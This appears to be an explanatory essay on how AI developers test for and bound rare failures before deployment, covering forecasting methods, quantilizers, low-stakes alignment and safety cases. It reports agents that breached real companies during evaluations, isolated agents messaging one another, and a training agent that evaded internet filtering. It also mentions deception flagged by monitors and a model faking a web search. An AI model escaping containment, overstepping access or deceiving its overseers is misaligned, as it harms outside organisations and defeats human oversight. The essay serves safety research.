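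In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast how likely the worst prompt is to produce an unwanted behaviour. For each test prompt, they measure the probability p that the model responds with that behaviour. They found that as the number of prompts n grows, −ln p for the worst prompt shrinks roughly as a power of n. For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of e⁻²⁰ (about two in a billion) and the worst of 1,000 has e⁻¹⁰ (about one in 22,000). Each tenfold increase halves the exponent, so the forecast is e⁻⁵ for 10,000 prompts and e⁻²·⁵, or 8%, for 100,000. At 8%, a dozen or so tries of that one prompt would probably produce a behaviour that testers would be unlikely to see if they tried each of the 1,000 prompts once.

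Jones and colleagues fit this curve to the ten worst test prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and leave cases where the distributions differ to later work.

OpenAI has tried to match its tests to the distribution of deployment conversations by replaying real ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take a conversation with an earlier model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and let the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then grades the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to notice that it's being tested. A detector classified at least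 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations, and its rate for replayed conversations was close to that for real ones.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, but they were usually better for behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The worst forecast, too low by a factor of 21, was for a model using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues add that a million replayed conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in ten million.

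Testers may also meet a kind of failure that nobody has defined. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, bound the probability that the next run shows a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. A simple version of their method works like a series of bets that each test will show no new kind of failure, at odds that would be fair if the probability of a new kind were u. If the true probability is u or more, a gambler making these bets has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20. So once the stake has grown that much, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the probability is below u.

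The developer may check the bound after every test and stop as soon as it is low enough, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval. But each clean test multiplies the stake by at most 1 + u, so getting the bound below one in a million takes at least about three million tests. The guarantee also assumes that deployment tasks come from a fixed distribution. Li and colleagues extend the method to tests from a different distribution, if the developer knows how the two distributions differ.

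### Letting the adversary shift the distribution

Suppose the developer doesn't know how the distribution will change, only that the change has a limit. An adversary may replace the original distribution p with any distribution p′, as long as no case becomes more than k times as likely. Write f(x) for the probability that the agent fails in case x. Then

Pr[failure under p′] = Σ p′(x) f(x) ≤ Σ k p(x) f(x)
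= k × Pr[failure under p]

If the original failure rate is one in a million and k = 1,000, the adversary can raise it to at most one in a thousand. At 100 million requests a day, daily failures could rise from 100 to as many as 100,000. The adversary can reach this limit by making every failing case exactly 1,000 times as likely and the other cases slightly less likely.

The inequality turns an average-case measurement into a worst-case guarantee over distributions. It needs no assumption about how the model works, but it does need a believable value of k. Williams and colleagues found that replaying conversations from GPT-5.2's users instead of GPT-5.4's changed the estimated rates by a factor of at most about 2.5. This suggests that ordinary changes in how people use a chatbot have modest effects on the failures OpenAI tracks. It doesn't measure k, however, because a few cases can become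 far more common without changing these rates much.

An attacker can produce a much larger k. If a prompt that appeared once in a trillion requests spreads online and then appears once in a thousand, k is a billion. The bound on the failure rate is then 1,000, which is useless to the company because no probability exceeds 1.

If a situation x was absent from the original distribution, then p(x) = 0, and the condition requires p′(x) = 0 however large k is. The guarantee therefore excludes that situation. A million test runs in which the agent lacks access to the cloud provider's old deletion endpoint are no evidence about what it will do once it has access. Companies deliberately give agents new tools, and Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of robustness to big changes in what a model can do.

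Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, however small. Suppose each input is at most a billion times as likely in deployment as in the wide distribution. By the inequality, to guarantee a failure rate below one in a million in deployment, developers would have to show that the rate on the wide distribution is below 10⁻¹⁵. Researchers have so far checked their estimates only down to about 10⁻⁹. Wu and Hilton note that the definition of catastrophe would also have to be so strict that the model couldn't meet it by accident on some strange input.

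### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) applies the same inequality to the actions an agent chooses. An ordinary optimiser picks the action with the highest score, which is dangerous if the score leaves something out. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the maintenance plans that human administrators would write. It ranks these plans by score, keeps the best fraction q of the probability, and picks one of the remaining plans at random, weighted by their probabilities in the base distribution.

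A quantilizer makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. So if an adversary assigns every plan a non-negative cost, with an average of at most C under the base distribution, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most C/q. Taylor also proves that no other selection method with the same guarantee gets a higher expected score.

For example, suppose one in a million of an administrator's plans would destroy the backups, a loss of $10 million. The average cost is then $10 per plan. If the agent picks from the best thousandth of plans, its expected cost is at most $10,000, and it destroys the backups with probability at most one in a thousand. Both limits hold even if every plan that destroys the backups scores highly.

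Plans that the base distribution never produces are less of a problem here, because the designer controls how the agent picks plans, though not which situations it may meet after testing. The quantilizer never picks a plan that no administrator would write, but its guarantee still depends on the context in which the harm from those plans was acceptable. If an engineer moves the backups onto a storage volume, many ordinary plans become harmful, and the old value of C no longer applies.

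The factor also compounds, so an agent that makes ten successive choices with q = 0.1 can make a sequence of actions 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was before. The designer can avoid this by having the agent choose a whole plan at once, but then the agent can't react to events while carrying it out.

### Mistakes that retraining can correct

Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) needs no bound on how far the distribution shifts. He calls a setting low-stakes if developers care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

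In a low-stakes setting, the developers keep training the agent during deployment. When new kinds of requests arrive, the agent gets some wrong, people label the mistakes, and training corrects them. If retraining takes a week, the agent makes 1,000 decisions a week, and no decision can do more than $1 of harm, then a sudden change in the requests causes at most $1,000 of harm before the correction. This is true even if the original distribution contained none of the new requests.

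This assumption removes the need for good behaviour on every input. A deceptive model that misbehaves only on a rare cue can do little damage before training changes it. The remaining problem, which Christiano wanted to study separately, is finding a training objective that reflects what people want. The human simulator from *Eliciting latent knowledge* would still be a problem, since people can't label mistakes they don't recognise.

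Deleting the backups isn't a low-stakes decision, but the company can make it closer to one by delaying every deletion, as Railway's dashboard did with its 48-hour wait. A delay helps only if the agent can't get around it and somebody notices the problem before the deletion happens. The slow corruption of the database is low-stakes only if the company can find and correct the pattern before the last clean backup disappears.

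### The world model as the range

When a single mistake would be too harmful, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, calls for a proof relative to a mathematical world model of the system's surroundings. The guarantee covers only the situations that model allows. For example, a proof that assumes the backups are in a fixed location no longer applies once an engineer moves them. The proof would cover the move if the model allowed the backups to be on any volume, but the verifier would have more to prove, and the agent would probably have to stop deleting volumes.

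The main objection is that nobody can write an adequate model of an open environment. Großmann imagines an AI system that helps a drug company optimise how a protein binds to its target. As far as anyone knows, the work is harmless. Then a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same work becomes useful for making a weapon. A world model written earlier couldn't have included that pathogen. Großmann adds that a widely used system changes people's preferences, and so the standard for judging it.

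Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model only has to describe what matters for its task. A model for checking translated computer code can cover far less than one for running a hospital. Where people can't assign probabilities, the model can include several possibilities, and the safety guarantee must then hold in all of them. Developers can also compare the model's predictions with what happens, and switch to a safe fallback when the two don't match.

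This is a good reply for narrow tasks, but in open environments it depends on noticing the disagreement in time. At PocketOS, the disappearance of the database might have been the first observation to contradict a model that lacked the old endpoint. Leaving possibilities open doesn't help with the pathogen either, unless somebody thought to include unknown pathogens. A specification that forbids any work a future pathogen might make dangerous would forbid a great deal of medicine.

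### Tests that reached real systems

A test environment is also a deployment context, and in 2026 several differed from what their operators had assumed. In July, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The operators had wrongly assumed that the agents couldn't reach real outside systems or each other.

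At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations going back to April. The evaluations were misconfigured, so the assumption that their set-up kept the models away from real targets was false. Anthropic reported in its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

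Training runs depend on the same kind of assumption. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes an incident on 20 September in which an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI had relied on filtering domain-name lookups to keep the agent off the internet, but this didn't stop it.

These incidents are evidence about premises that the deployment theorems need, though they don't refute the theorems themselves. An evaluator who counts a simulated attack as harmless assumes that it stays in the simulation. *Containment Verification* assumes that the agent can act only through the listed actions. Developers can't undo a break-in at another company by discarding the model and starting again, so training isn't always as low-stakes as they would naturally assume. Isolation matters even more for the methods that estimate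 rare failures, since some of them deliberately make a model less safe.

Williams and colleagues test an unreleased model with a second language model imitating its tools' responses, because with live tools the harms they want to forecast could happen during the test. When the second model had enough information about the original session, a model asked to tell the real session from the simulated one did no better than chance. Some of that information came from read-only access to network services, so the simulation's safety still depends on that access actually being read-only, which somebody has to check.

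### What a safety case assumes

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) includes in the setting the users, online services and physical infrastructure that the system interacts with. The developer argues that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period, called the deployment window, is below a threshold such as 0.1%. To extend the window, the developer needs a new assessment.

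Clymer and colleagues divide the work into six steps:

1. Define the whole system, including its human reviewers and supporting software, and the proposed deployment.
2. List the unacceptable outcomes.
3. Justify the assumptions about the deployment setting.
4. Divide the system into smaller subsystems.
5. Assess the risk that each subsystem causes one of these outcomes alone.
6. Assess the risk from subsystems acting together.

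The examples given for the third step are that nobody can steal the model's weights and that companies allowed to fine-tune the model will follow the terms of service. For the company's server agent, the list would include that the agent cannot reach any access token with wider permissions, that the backups are on separate storage, and that no deletion takes effect immediately. All three would have been false at PocketOS. The sixth step would have to cover contact between agents that are supposed to be isolated, as in the Hugging Face incident.

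Some safety arguments depend more on the deployment setting than others. A developer who can show that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe in any realistic setting needs few assumptions about where it runs. If the developer instead relies on monitoring and restricted access, they have to show that these measures are in place and that they work. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on incapability first and on control measures as models become more powerful. If so, safety cases will depend more on deployment details, and mistakes about those details will also become more dangerous.

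The system cards that developers publish with new models often give failure rates on a set of test prompts rather than a probability of catastrophe over a deployment window. Reichherzer and colleagues cite OpenAI's card for o1, in which a monitor flagged 0.17% of responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts as deceptive, and its card for GPT-6 Astra, which gives a rate of 0.0% for attempts to get around an automatic reviewer. A reader can't estimate risk from such a figure without knowing how the tests compare with actual use.

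The forecasts by Williams and colleagues come closer to what a safety case needs, because the researchers specify which traffic the forecasts cover and check the predictions after release. Their main results exclude business accounts, files attached to conversations, access through OpenAI's API, and its coding agent Codex. They tested simulated tools separately, on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI's own employees. OpenAI has therefore not checked these forecasts for companies that connect a model to their servers through the API, and those companies have to justify their own assumptions about what the agent can reach.
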